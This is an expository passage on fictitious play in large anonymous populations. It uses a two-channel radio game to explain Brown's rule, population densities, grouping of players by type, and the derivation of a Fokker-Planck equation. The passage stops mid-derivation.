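# Mean-field fictitious play in large anonymous populations and its Fokker-Planck description

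## Fictitious play, anonymous games and population distributions

Fictitious play is a rule for learning in games. Each player counts opponents' past actions, uses the proportions to forecast what they will do next, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff against that forecast. George W. Brown devised the rule around 1950 as a way to compute solutions of games, and economists later adopted it as a model of how people might learn. In mean-field fictitious play, a very large population follows this rule and its members meet at random, so each player has a different history. Tracking thousands of histories individually is impractical, so the theory tracks the density of players over possible histories. This density changes according to a Fokker-Planck equation, a type of equation physicists first used to describe particles that drift and are jostled.

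### A game with two actions

Suppose two radio operators each pick one of two channels, L or R, without knowing what the other will pick. If they pick different channels, both messages get through and each operator earns 1. If they pick the same channel, the signals collide and each earns 0. L and R are the actions, the numbers are the payoffs, and a payoff table lists the payoffs for every combination of actions:

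| | Other plays L | Other plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Play L | 0 | 1 |
| Play R | 1 | 0 |

Perepelitsa (2019), in *Learning by Fictitious Play in Large Populations*, calls this a game of persistent miscoordination, for a reason that will appear shortly.

A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player expects the other to do. An operator who thinks the other will play L with probability *p* expects 1 − *p* from playing L and *p* from playing R, so L is the best response when *p* is below one half and R when it is above. At one half, the two actions have the same expected payoff. A mixed strategy is a random choice between actions with set probabilities, such as "L with probability 0.3, otherwise R".

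In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response to the others. The radio game has three. In two of them, one operator plays L, the other plays R, and each earns 1. In the third, both choose by tossing a fair coin, and each earns 1/2 on average. Only in the third do both players use the same strategy, which will matter once there is a crowd of interchangeable players and nobody is assigned to play L.

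### Brown's rule, run by hand

Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a six-page memorandum for the RAND Corporation, presented several dynamical systems whose steady states solve a game. The published account of fictitious play followed in 1951. In the form now standard, each player holds a record, one number per action, and repeats these steps every round:

1. Divide each number in the record by the total. The result is the player's belief about how often the opponent plays each action.
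2. Play a best response to that belief.
3. See what the opponent played, and add 1 to that action's entry in the record.

Each player's record needs starting weights so that the player has a belief to respond to in the first round. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, allow any weights that are nonnegative and not all zero. They also point out that the rule is Bayesian for a player who is sure that the opponent draws from one fixed, unknown mixed strategy in every round, and whose initial uncertainty about that strategy follows a Dirichlet distribution.

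Both radio operators now start with the record (0, 1.5), meaning no imaginary sightings of L and one and a half of R. The following run was calculated for this example.

| Round | Record (L, R) | Belief that the other plays L | Both play | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1.5) | 0 | L | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1.5) | 0.400 | L | 0 |
| 3 | (2, 1.5) | 0.571 | R | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 2.5) | 0.444 | L | 0 |
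| 5 | (3, 2.5) | 0.545 | R | 0 |
| 6 | (3, 3.5) | 0.462 | L | 0 |
| 101 | (51, 50.5) | 0.502 | R | 0 |

Each operator expects R, so each plays L, and they collide in this and every later round. After the first round, the two entries in the record always differ by exactly one half, so there is never a tie to break, and after *n* rounds the belief is 1/(4(*n* + 1.5)) away from one half. Both players' beliefs therefore converge to the coin-tossing equilibrium, but the players earn nothing, whereas two people who really tossed coins would have made about 50 each in a hundred rounds.

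Fudenberg and Kreps found the phenomenon in a slightly different payoff table, a "battle of the sexes" in which successful coordination pays one player 2 and the other 1. Beliefs again tend to the mixed equilibrium, here 2/3 and 1/3, and the players again earn zero forever. Fudenberg and Kreps reject the defence that a mixed equilibrium only describes beliefs, which do converge, because it requires players to overlook a perfect correlation between their own actions and their opponent's, repeated in every round. Convergence of beliefs is different from convergence of behaviour, and anyone proposing a theory has to say which one they are claiming.

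*Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play* (Fudenberg and Takahashi, 2011) recounts that the early literature treated fictitious play as reasoning a player does before the game, and counted the sequence A, B, A, B as equivalent to a 50–50 lottery. That is fine for computing a solution. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that the method finds the value of any two-player zero-sum game, though Lloyd Shapley later showed that it can fail in other games. In an example from UCLA's teaching notes, *Approximating the Solution*, each player has three actions and the value is 0.5, and fifteen rounds are enough to bound the value between 0.385 and 0.5. Treating the sequence as a lottery becomes a problem when the players actually play it and an opponent could notice the alternation.

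The collision example is quite fragile, partly because it depends on timing. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, observed that in Brown's version the players update in turn, so the second player sees the first player's latest move before choosing. Simultaneous updating became the norm only later. If the operators in the radio game take turns, starting from the same records, they collide once. In round two the first operator plays L again, and the second, having now seen L twice, switches to R. They coordinate from then on.

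The example also requires perfectly balanced payoffs. Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, proved that fictitious players end up coordinating in almost every two-by-two coordination game. The radio game becomes one when one player's labels are swapped. Players who collide every time must play L equally often, and their beliefs must approach the mixed equilibrium, so the failure can last only if both play L with the same probability in that equilibrium. A small change to one payoff makes those probabilities differ. If the first operator earns 1.1 instead of 1 for playing L against R, that operator's switching point moves from 0.5 to about 0.524, and the two operators collide for ten more rounds, separate in round eleven, and stay separated.

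With two actions, the pathology is a knife-edge case. Fudenberg and Kreps knew this and conjectured that larger games have more robust examples. They pointed to rock-paper-scissors, where for most starting weights fictitious players converge to the equilibrium frequencies while their actions almost never match. They could not prove that this pattern survives small changes in the payoffs.

### From two players to a crowd

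Another odd feature of Brown's rule is that players never look ahead. Fudenberg and Kreps give a game where a player does better by looking ahead. One of her actions is better whatever the opponent does, but if she plays it every time, an opponent using fictitious play settles on a reply that gives her 2. If she always plays the worse action instead, the opponent learns a different reply and she gets 3. A reasonably patient player who faces the same opponent repeatedly ought to exploit this.

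In a crowd, the temptation mostly disappears. Fudenberg and Kreps imagine five thousand players in each role, with repeat meetings rare and nobody aware of how today's opponent behaved in the past. Teaching a stranger a lesson is pointless if the stranger won't be back. They tell the story in three ways:

- Chance picks one group to play at each date, and everyone sees what that group did.
- Everyone plays at each date, and afterwards everyone hears the totals, e.g. that twenty percent chose L.
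- Everyone plays at each date, and each player remembers only the matches that he or she took part in.

With public information, players who start with the same record keep the same record. With private information their records can diverge, which can change how the population behaves. Fudenberg and Takahashi illustrate this with players who respond only to the last thing they saw. Suppose ten people play the radio game in random pairs and six of them choose L. If all ten see the totals, all ten play R next, then all play L, and so on, colliding every time. If each sees only their partner's choice, exactly six have just met an L player, so six play R next and four play L. The number playing L then alternates between six and four.

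A game is anonymous if a player's payoff depends on the player's own action and on how many others take each action, but not on who they are. With random pairing, the radio game is anonymous, at least in expected payoffs, because a player who chooses L earns, on average, the fraction of the other players who are on R. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2019) traces the theory for idealised infinite populations back to a 1973 paper by Schmeidler. "Nonatomic" means that no single player has any weight in the total.

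In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many of the others choose each action, not on which of them do, so proportions can replace a full list of who does what. With 1,000 players and two actions, such a list can take 2^1000 forms, a number with 302 digits, while the number of players on L can take only 1,001 values. If players choose independently, the share on L is also nearly fixed in a large enough population. When each chooses L with probability one half, the share typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points among 10 players, 1.6 points among 1,000, and 0.16 points among 100,000. This result depends on independence, and the two colliding operators are an example of what happens without it.

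### Density, drift and diffusion

The share of players choosing each action describes what a population is doing, but players learn by updating their records of past play, and each player has a separate record. The tools for handling so many records come from physics and are easiest to understand through the example of a crowd of walkers.

Ten thousand people start at the same spot on a long straight road. Every second, each person independently steps one metre forward with probability 0.55 or one metre back with probability 0.45. No one can predict where a particular walker will be after an hour, but we can predict roughly how the crowd will be spread along the road. The crowd's density *f*(*x*, *t*) is a curve over the road, and the area under it between two points is the fraction of walkers between them at time *t*.

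The curve moves forward (drift) because the coin gives everyone the same average push of 0.1 metres per second. It also widens (diffusion) because the tosses are separate and some walkers are luckier than others. Drift grows in proportion to time and diffusion in proportion to its square root, so drift dominates over long periods. After 100 seconds, the centre of the crowd has moved 10 metres and the typical distance from the centre is also about 10 metres. After 10,000 seconds, the centre has moved 1,000 metres and the typical distance from it is only about 100 metres.

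A Fokker-Planck equation puts both effects in one line:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = -v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + D\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x^2}$$

The push *v* is 0.1, and *D*, about 0.5, is half the variance added each second. The *v* term shifts the curve without changing its shape. The *D* term lowers the peaks, where more walkers leave than arrive, and fills the hollows. Without the *D* term, the equation reduces to a drift equation.

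A player's record behaves much like one of these walkers. In the radio game, the gap between a player's L entry and R entry goes up by one whenever the player meets an L and down by one whenever the player meets an R. If 55 percent of a big population is on L, the gaps move exactly as the walkers do. Unlike the bias of the walkers' coin, however, the share of players on L changes over time. Players whose gap is above zero play R, so as the gaps drift upwards across zero, fewer people play L and the upward drift weakens. The drift therefore depends on the density of the gaps, which makes the equation for fictitious play nonlinear.

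Perepelitsa adds a small amount *h* to the record for each observation instead of 1. Over 1/*h* observations, the drift adds up to the same distance for any *h*, while the random spread is only of order √*h*. The diffusion term in the resulting equation therefore has a factor of *h*, and one can often ignore this term when *h* is small.

### Four things called a distribution

In this literature, "the distribution of the population" can mean four different things. An example with 1,000 people playing the radio game is enough to distinguish three of them.

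The simplest description of the population is the share of players choosing each action, such as 50 percent on L and 50 percent on R. With two actions, one share is enough to determine everyone's current expected payoff.

Predicting what happens next requires the density of records, or of beliefs, across players, because two populations with the same shares and the same average belief can respond differently to what they see. Suppose half the players hold the record (9, 1) and play R, while the other half hold (1, 9) and play L. If the records are instead (5.1, 4.9) and (4.9, 5.1), the shares and the average belief are still even. But an L player in the first population switches to R only after seeing L nine times in a row, while one in the second switches after seeing it once. Perepelitsa's equation describes the density of records, which is the central object in mean-field fictitious play.

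The population can also be described by a probability distribution over its possible states. If a single coin toss decides whether all 1,000 players choose L or all choose R, the expected share on L is one half, but the actual share is always zero or one, and everybody earns zero, like the two operators. An even split has the same expected share, but players earn about 1/2. Unlike an average share, a distribution over population states distinguishes these cases, but it is a much larger object. In Perepelitsa's derivation, the corresponding object is a joint density over all players' records, which for 1,000 players and two actions is a function of 2,000 variables. Reducing it to a density in two variables requires assuming that the records of two randomly chosen players are independent.

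The fourth meaning comes from mean field games, a related theory in which each of very many players controls their own state over time, such as their position in a crowded building, and bears costs that depend on where everyone else is. The density there is a density of positions. It also obeys a Fokker-Planck equation, so the two theories look similar on paper, but it changes because players move, whereas a density of records changes because players learn. The density of positions would keep changing even if every player had forecast the crowd perfectly from the start.

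## Choosing what to count: actions, records, groups and types

To write an equation for the density of records, a modeller first has to specify what players see, how long they remember it, how they turn it into an action, and whom they meet. Each of these assumptions changes a particular part of the equation. The modeller then has to decide which players can share a density.

### What players see, remember and do

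In Perepelitsa's model, each player sees only the action of a randomly chosen opponent. Suppose 60 percent of the population plays L and each observation adds *h* = 0.01 to the player's record. After 100 meetings, a player's L entry has grown by 0.6 on average, but some players meet more L players than others, so individual increases typically differ from 0.6 by about 0.05. The diffusion term in the equation comes from this random variation.

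Players who see more have less luck. If each player looks at *k* different people out of *N* and adds *h* times the fraction on L, the variance of one addition is

$$h^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

where *p* is the population share on L. With samples of five from a large population, the typical deviation after 100 rounds drops from 0.05 to about 0.02. When *k* equals *N* it is zero. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, work at this end of the scale. Their players observe the average behaviour of each population they face, and the resulting equation has drift but no diffusion.

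The diffusion term requires each player to see a separate sample. If everyone sees the same random sample, as when the whole population watches one randomly chosen group play, all the records jump together. The density then shifts as a whole without spreading out, and the equation needs a random drift instead of a diffusion term.

At each observation a player multiplies the old record by 1 − *μh*, where *μ* is the memory factor, and then adds *h* to the entry for the observed action. With *μ* = 1 and *h* = 0.01, an observation loses half its weight after 69 further observations, and the record's total settles at 1/*μ*, which is 1. From then on, a new observation can shift the player's belief by up to about 0.01. With *μ* = 0 the total keeps growing, and after 10,000 observations a new one shifts the belief by at most 0.0001. In the equation, a positive memory factor adds −*μx* to the drift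 of a record *x*. This pulls large records down more strongly than small ones and so narrows the density. With perfect memory (*μ* = 0), only diffusion changes the density's shape. When *μh* = 1, players remember only their last observation, so their beliefs jump between 0 and 1 and an equation based on small steps cannot describe them.

The response rule determines how the density feeds back into the drift. With exact best responses in the radio game, the share on L is the fraction of records on one side of a line. This causes no trouble as long as hardly anyone is exactly on the line, which Perepelitsa assumes. Hu and colleagues instead use a logit response, which for two actions is

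$$P(\text{play L}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_L-u_R)}}$$

where *u* is an action's expected payoff. An operator who thinks the other will play L with probability 0.45 expects 0.55 from L and 0.45 from R. The exact best response is L for certain. The logit response is L with probability 0.73 if *β* is 10, and 0.52 if *β* is 1. Smoothing makes the drift change gradually as beliefs change, but it also moves the resting points, from Nash equilibria to quantal response equilibria.

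Payoffs also depend on whom players meet. Suppose 1,000 operators are in 500 permanent pairs and all follow Brown's rule. In half the pairs, both partners start with the record (0, 1.5), so they collide in every round, like the two operators in the earlier run. In the other half, both start with (1.5, 0) and also collide in every round, but on the opposite action. Exactly half the operators therefore play L in each round. Random matching at that share would give each operator an expected payoff of about 1/2 per round, but in these fixed pairs every operator gets zero.

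A single density of records can't represent play in fixed pairs, because it doesn't show how each player's record relates to the partner's. That requires a density over pairs of records, which has four variables instead of two. Perepelitsa treats players' records as independent, arguing that the same pair rarely meets twice in a large population. With 1,000 players matched at random, a player has a 1 in 999 chance of meeting the same partner in the next round, whereas fixed partners always meet again.

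### Counting heads

To find how many head counts (totals of players on each action) are possible in an anonymous game with *N* players and *n* actions, picture *N* identical marks in a row, with *n* − 1 dividers that separate the players on one action from those on the next. Every placement of the dividers gives a different head count, so there are

$$\binom{N+n-1}{n-1}$$

of them. With 100 players and three actions, that means choosing 2 positions out of 102, which can be done in 5,151 ways. A full list of who does what can take 3^100 forms, or about 5 × 10^47.

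Anonymity is often partial. For example, 50 of the players might have strong transmitters and 50 weak ones, and it matters which kind is on your channel. Each half then has to be counted separately. Each head count has 1,326 possible values, and any value for one half can occur with any value for the other.

| How the 100 players are divided | Possible head counts |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 5,151 |
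| Two groups of 50 | 1,758,276 |
| Four groups of 25 | about 1.5 × 10^10 |
| Ten groups of 10 | about 1.6 × 10^18 |
| 100 groups of one | about 5 × 10^47 |

So if the modeller makes many distinctions, most of the reduction in the number of states is lost. This is a problem for exact calculations, which must assign a probability to every head count. The mean-field description is less affected. It follows only the typical course of each group and ignores the probabilities of other courses, so a second group adds a second density instead of multiplying the number of states by 1,326.

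### Groups and how they interact

A group is a set of players who have the same payoffs and opponents and are described by a single density. A player's group should depend only on permanent traits. In *Dynamic population games*, Elokda, Censi and Bolognani (2021) distinguish an agent's type, which is fixed, from its state, which changes with events. Their example of a state is the hunger of a bird deciding whether to fight over prey. In fictitious play, payoffs are part of a player's type, and the player's record is a state. Two operators with the same payoffs but very different records are therefore in the same group, at different points of its density.

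Groups affect each other only through their average behaviour. Write $\bar x_k$ for the vector of population shares within group *k*, and $w_{gk}$ for the probability that a member of group *g* meets a member of group *k*. The average observation of a player in group *g* is then

$$\sum_k w_{gk}\,\bar x_k$$

and this sum drives the drift of that group's density.

Suppose 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B choose L. If the groups are of equal size and everyone mixes, all players see L half the time. If A meets only B, members of A see L 20 percent of the time and members of B see it 80 percent of the time, so their records drift in different directions. Payoffs also differ from the mixed case, because opponents choose different channels with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while a model that lumped the groups together would give 0.5.

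In the model of Hu and colleagues, players distinguish between groups of opponents and keep a separate record for each neighbouring group. A player with three neighbouring groups and two actions to watch therefore has six entries. Hu and colleagues avoid a density in six variables by treating beliefs about different groups as independent and using one density for the beliefs about each group.

### Private payoffs

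Groups are convenient when there are only a few kinds of player. But suppose each radio operator has a private taste *θ* for channel L, which is added to the operator's payoff on L, and tastes are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The operators may then all differ, in which case grouping identical players would put each operator in a separate group.

An operator who expects a fraction *x* of the others to be on L gets 1 − *x* + *θ* from L and *x* from R, and so chooses L if *θ* is above 2*x* − 1. A fraction 1 − *x* of the operators have tastes that high. The distribution of tastes is therefore enough to predict how the population will respond to *x*, without knowing which operator has which taste.

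Ely and Sandholm (2004), in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, worked out when this shortcut is legitimate. Their players have a whole distribution of payoff functions, and each particular function belongs to a negligible fraction of the population. All players reconsider their actions at the same rate, and when they do, they switch to a best response to the current population shares. A complete description of the population, which Ely and Sandholm call a Bayesian strategy *σ*, specifies what every type is doing. It changes according to

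$$\dot\sigma = B(E\sigma)-\sigma$$

where *Eσ* is the vector of population shares and *B* gives every type's best response to it. Ely and Sandholm proved that the shares *x* = *Eσ* then obey an equation of their own:

$$\dot x = E\,B(x)-x$$

Types affect where the population is heading only through the shares. For the operators with tastes, the equation for the share on L is $\dot x = 1-2x$. If 80 percent start on L, the share at time *t* is 0.5 + 0.3*e*^(−2*t*), no matter which operators make up that 80 percent.

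Ely and Sandholm need two conditions. At any population shares, the types with more than one best response must have zero total weight, and a small change in the shares must change the best responses of only a correspondingly small fraction of players. Both hold, for example, if payoff tables vary across the population with a bounded density over a bounded range. They fail if a large group of players has identical payoffs, because the whole group can be indifferent at once. Diversity also removes an oddity of the ordinary best-response dynamics, in which a population with common payoffs can be at a Nash equilibrium and then leave it, because indifferent players may switch in any proportions.

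The shares don't show which operators chose which action. Suppose the operators on L are the half who prefer R. The share is already at its equilibrium value of 0.5 and stays there, while operators gradually switch to the actions they prefer and the average taste payoff rises from −0.25 towards 0.25, following 0.25(1 − 2*e*^(−*t*)). This omission matters a lot for questions about who gets what, but not for questions of stability, since Ely and Sandholm proved that an equilibrium of the full system is stable exactly when the corresponding shares are stable under the smaller equation.

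The shortcut also depends on everyone reconsidering equally often. Suppose operators switch at a rate equal to what they would gain, and half of them start on L, namely those with tastes below −0.5 or above 0.5. A quarter of the population is wrongly on L and would gain 0.75 on average by switching, while another quarter is wrongly on R and would gain 0.25 on average. The share on L therefore starts to fall at a rate of 0.125. If everyone had started on their preferred channel, the share would also have been 0.5 but would not have moved. Because the same share can change at different rates, no equation in the shares alone can describe both cases.

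This carries over directly to fictitious play if everyone responds to the public average of all past play. Ely and Sandholm show that beliefs then follow the equation for the shares, except that the speed of learning falls as 1/*t*. If records are private, each player has both a type and a record, so the argument needs one more step. With random matching, what players see doesn't depend on their own type. Types and records that are independent at the start therefore remain independent in a very large population, provided all types update in the same way. This means that the same average over types applies at all times. Among players who believe that the other will play L with probability *p*, a fraction 1 − *p* choose L. The density of records then evolves as if everyone were using this smooth response rule, even though each player is playing an exact best response.

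### Fictitious play for a continuum of players

The same idea gives an algorithm for computing equilibria. Rabinovich, Gerding and colleagues, in *Generalised Fictitious Play for a Continuum of Anonymous Players*, start with a belief about how often the population plays each action and repeat three steps:

1. Find the best action for every type. If payoffs are linear in the type, each action's payoff is a straight line, and the best action is whichever line is highest. This cuts the range of types into intervals, at most one per action.
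2. Add up the weight of the types in each interval to get the new action frequencies.
3. Average these frequencies into the belief.

The operators with tastes start out believing that 80 percent play L, so only the 20 percent with a taste above 0.6 choose L. Rabinovich and colleagues give the starting belief no weight in the first average, so the belief becomes 20 percent. Now 80 percent choose L, and the belief becomes the average of 20 and 80 percent, which is 50 percent, and stays there. In the resulting equilibrium, operators with a positive taste play L, the rest play R, and nobody randomises.

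Rabinovich and colleagues applied the method to simultaneous auctions in which each bidder has a private value for the item. Repeatedly best-responding to the latest strategy, a simpler procedure, fails to converge there. The example also shows that a continuum of types doesn't require a large population, since a bidder with only two rivals who doesn't know their values still has to consider the whole range of possible values.

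In a follow-up paper, *Computing pure Bayesian-Nash equilibria in games with finite actions and continuous types*, Rabinovich, Naroditskiy and colleagues (2013) proved that if the beliefs converge, some equilibrium without randomisation produces exactly those action frequencies. They also showed how to recover this equilibrium when payoffs are linear in the type, but they did not prove in general that beliefs converge.

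Hadikhanloo (2017), in *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games*, did prove convergence, for a narrower class of games. All players have the same cost function *J*(*a*, *η*), which depends on the player's own action *a* and the distribution *η* of everyone's actions, but different players may have different actions to choose from. The main condition is that costs are monotone. For any two distributions *η* and *η*′,

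$$\int \big(J(a,\eta)-J(a,\eta')\big)\,d(\eta-\eta')(a)\;\ge\;0$$

Roughly, an action's cost rises as more people take it. If a channel's cost is the fraction of players on it, and that fraction is *x* under one distribution and *x*′ under the other, the integral is 2(*x* − *x*′)², so the radio game qualifies. Hadikhanloo also assumes some continuity and compactness conditions, and that against any distribution, almost every player has only one best action. Under these assumptions, both the average of past play and the current play converge to the unique equilibrium.

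The plain radio game fails the single-best-action condition because every operator is indifferent at an even split. If the population shares one public belief, everyone then switches between L and R together, and only the average of past play converges. Private tastes fix this, and they fit into Hadikhanloo's framework if we attach each operator's taste to the actions available to that operator. The tastes cancel out of the monotonicity condition, and at an even split only an operator with a taste of exactly zero is indifferent, so current play converges along with beliefs.

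### Tracking only the average

So far, the players have been anonymous to each other from the start. In classical fictitious play, however, each player keeps a separate record for every opponent, so with 400 players each keeps 399 records. *Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2013) studies players who track only the average. Each player pools everyone's past actions, including their own, into a single distribution called the centroid, then best-responds as if every opponent were independently drawing actions from it.

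Swenson and colleagues assume that all players have the same actions and the same payoff function, and that swapping the actions of any two players leaves the payoff unchanged. They later relax this to potential games, in which a single function, the potential, gives the gain or loss from any one player's change of action. Swapping must then leave the potential unchanged. Players may use estimates of the centroid if the errors shrink at least as fast as log *t*/*t*^*r* for some positive *r*. They can achieve this by averaging their estimates with a few neighbours in a network once per round.

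Under these assumptions, the centroid converges to the set of equilibria in which all players use the same mixed strategy. This result concerns the average player and leaves open what any individual does. The two radio operators satisfy every assumption. If both start with L and always break ties in favour of L, they play L, R, L, R together. The centroid still converges to one half, but the operators collide every round and earn nothing. Even without these collisions, the method can't reach the better equilibria, in which one operator takes L and the other takes R, because the players' strategies differ there. Swenson and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for the simplification.

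The simplification makes best responses easy to compute. If *q* is the centroid's weight on a channel, the number of the other *N* − 1 players on that channel has a binomial distribution, which a simple formula gives. Swenson and colleagues contrast this with classical fictitious play, where the opponents' frequencies all differ and their formula sums over a number of combinations that grows rapidly with the number of players. This comparison overstates the gain here, because one can instead build up the distribution by adding one opponent at a time. For 400 players, that takes about 80,000 small steps per channel, which is slower than the binomial formula but feasible. The centroid also saves memory, since its size doesn't depend on the number of players. In simulations with 50, 200 and 500 users sharing ten channels, the number of users made little difference to the speed of convergence,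 though Swenson and colleagues have no proof that this holds in general.

Players can also be divided into several classes, with one centroid per class. Two players can share a class if swapping their actions never changes the potential. A single class for everyone gives the method just described, and a separate class for each player gives classical fictitious play. The convergence result holds for any such division, and the limit is an equilibrium in which members of the same class use the same strategy.

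### How finely to group

The swapping condition is a good test for players who are exactly interchangeable, but real players rarely are, and Swenson and colleagues give no bound on the error from merging players who are merely similar. A modeller can estimate the error directly:

1. Leave differences in records alone, because the density already represents them.
2. Put players in the same group if swapping them would change nobody's payoff and they meet the same people and update in the same way.
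3. If payoffs vary continuously but meetings and updating don't, average the response over types and keep a single density.
4. For any other groups that might be merged, compute the average response with and without merging, over the range of beliefs that players are likely to hold. The difference is the bias that merging adds to the drift.
5. Compare the bias with the sampling error. For *m* players who independently choose L with probability *p*, the share on L typically misses *p* by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*).

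Suppose there are two groups of 100 operators. Operators in group A gain an extra 0.1 from playing L, and those in group B lose 0.1. All of them use the logit rule with *β* = 5 and believe that the other operator will play L with probability 0.6. Members of A then play L with probability 0.378 and members of B with probability 0.182, for an average of 0.280. If the groups were merged into one whose members neither gained nor lost extra from playing L, each member would play L with probability 0.269.

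If everyone mixes, only the average share matters, and merging the groups gets it wrong by 0.011. The share among 200 players fluctuates by about 0.031, so the error would go unnoticed in any one round. But the error has the same direction every round, while the random fluctuations partly cancel out. When the share is averaged over about eight rounds at these beliefs, its fluctuation shrinks to the size of the error, so it is better to keep the groups separate for a long run.

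If some players meet only group A, merging the groups is a bad idea from the start. Those players would face a share of 0.378, while the merged model has 0.269. The error of 0.109 is more than twice the sampling error of 0.049 for 100 players.

Splitting can also make groups too small to describe with a density. In a group of four players who each choose L about half the time, the share on L typically differs from one half by about 0.25, so a density for that group poorly predicts what its opponents will face. It is better to simulate those four players individually and use densities for the large groups around them.

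## Deriving the Fokker-Planck equation from matches between players

Once the modeller has fixed a group and an observation rule, the equation for the group's density of records follows from what happens in a single match. Economists had used this approach before Perepelitsa. Hopkins (1995), in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation*, derived how the distribution of beliefs changes when an infinite population uses fictitious play. Ramsza and Seymour (2010), in *Fictitious play in an evolutionary environment*, derived two approximations: a first-order equation, which they solved explicitly, and a diffusion equation, which they considered better but found much harder to analyse. Perepelitsa's 2019 derivation starts from individual matches between a finite number of players, which makes it easier to see where each assumption is used.

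### One match

In each round, chance picks two of the *N* players. They play the game once, each sees the other's action, and nobody else learns anything. If the opponent plays action *j*, a player with record *x* replaces it with

$$(1-\mu h)\,x+h\,e_j$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere. The change in the record is therefore $h(e_j-\mu x)$. With *μ* = 1 and *h* = 0.01, an operator with the record (0.2, 0.8) moves to (0.208, 0.792) after meeting an L player and to (0.198, 0.802) after meeting an R player.

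A round lasts 2*h*/*N* units of time. With 1,000 players and *h* = 0.01, one unit of time contains 50,000 rounds, and since each round involves two players, each player has about 100 matches. In general, a player has about 1/*h* matches per unit of time and each match adds *h* to the player's record, so observations add about 1 to the record per unit of time, whatever the population size and the step size.

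### From all the records to one

Write *X* for the list of all *N* records and *w*(*X*, *t*) for their joint density. Players' actions depend only on their current records, so *w* in one round determines *w* in the next. Let $T_{ij}X$ be the list after players *i* and *j* have played, and *δ* the length of a round. Then for any quantity *φ*(*X*) that one might compute from the records,

$$\int \phi(X)\,\big[w(X,t+\delta)-w(X,t)\big]\,dX=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\int\big[\phi(T_{ij}X)-\phi(X)\big]\,w(X,t)\,dX$$

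The right-hand side is the average change in *φ* over all the pairs that could be randomly drawn. This is a master equation, which describes how the probabilities of a finite population's states change. It is exact, but it still involves every player's record. (Mean field game theory uses the name "master equation" for a different equation.)

To get down to the density *f*(*x*, *t*) of one player's record, let *φ* be the average over players of some smooth quantity *ψ*(*x*), such as the L entry or its square. Knowing how the average of every such quantity changes is as good as knowing how the density changes. A match alters two of the *N* terms in the average, so

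$$\int \psi(x)\,\big[f(x,t+\delta)-f(x,t)\big]\,dx=\frac{2}{N}\iint\Big[\psi\big(x+h(b(y)-\mu x)\big)-\psi(x)\Big]\,g(x,y,t)\,dx\,dy$$

Here *b*(*y*) is the best response of a player with record *y*, written as one of the $e_j$, and *g*(*x*, *y*, *t*) is the joint density of the records of two different players picked at random.

The preprint mistakenly gives the probability of playing L here as the first entry of the record divided by the total. That is the choice rule in Perepelitsa's (2019) companion paper, *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations*, where players pick actions in proportion to the rewards those actions have brought. A fictitious player plays a best response, so the probability must be 1 or 0, as it is in the rest of the derivation. The companion paper mistakenly counts the factor of 2 twice, which makes its equation run twice as fast but changes nothing else.

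We can't yet solve for *f*, because what a player sees depends on the partner's record, and only *g* describes how the two records are related. An equation for *g* would in turn involve the density of three players' records, since either member of a pair may play next with somebody else. The equation for that density would involve the density of four players' records, and so on up to *w*.

### The independence closure

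Perepelitsa breaks the chain at its first link by assuming that the records of two randomly chosen players are independent:

$$g(x,y,t)=f(x,t)\,f(y,t)$$

The assumption comes from physics. According to *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos*, Ludwig Boltzmann derived his equation for gases under a hypothesis of molecular "chaos", and in the 1950s Mark Kac defined chaos exactly, as independence in the limit of many particles. Kac also proved that a simplified model of a gas, in which particles collide in pairs, preserves chaos over time. This property is called propagation of chaos. Modellers of interacting agents now make the substitution routinely, as in *Kinetic models for systems of interacting agents with multiple microscopic states* (2023).

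For fictitious play, independence means that a player's own record gives no information about the next opponent's. This is never exactly true in a finite population. If 500 operators have records that favour L and 500 have records that favour R, then for an operator in the first group, 499 of the 999 possible partners also have records that favour L. That fraction is 0.4995 instead of 0.5, which hardly matters. But the closure is badly wrong for players in permanent pairs, because their records depend on each other's past actions.

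The closure also fails when a common cause has shaped everyone's record, as when one coin toss decides whether all operators start with (0, 1.5) or all start with (1.5, 0). Under the closure, an operator would meet opponents with each record half the time, but every opponent has the same record as the operator. Solving the equation separately for heads and for tails fixes this.

The closure excludes statistical correlation between players. Perepelitsa writes that it also excludes any coordination, but players can still act alike because they started alike. If everyone is certain to start with (0, 1.5), any two records are trivially independent, the closure holds, and everyone plays L and collides. Hopkins notes that a population in which everyone starts with identical beliefs and plays in every round reproduces the two-player cycle exactly.

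Perepelitsa argues that players' records stay independent once play begins because the same two people rarely meet again in a large population. This argument is weaker than it looks, because each player has many matches over the time the equation describes. Among 1,000 players with *h* = 0.01, each has about 100 matches per unit of time, and about five of these are against someone the player has already met in that time. With *h* = 0.001, a player meets every other player about once per unit of time, so repeat meetings are common.

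A better reason is that no single opponent has much influence on a player, since each supplies about 1/*N* of what the player observes. Smaller steps don't change that fraction, because they reduce the weight of each meeting in the same proportion as they increase the frequency of meetings.

### Expanding in small steps

Under the closure, the partner's record matters only through the action it produces. The fraction of partners who play *j* is

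$$\bar b_j(t)=\int b_j(y)\,f(y,t)\,dy$$

and the vector $\bar b(t)$ is the mean best response. Since everyone plays a best response, it is also the vector of population shares.

Each match changes a record only slightly, so a Taylor expansion gives the change in *ψ*. With $v=e_j-\mu x$,

$$\psi(x+hv)-\psi(x)=h\sum_k v_k\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x_k}+\frac{h^2}{2}\sum_{k,l}v_kv_l\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial x_k\,\partial x_l}+\dots$$

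The remaining steps are bookkeeping:

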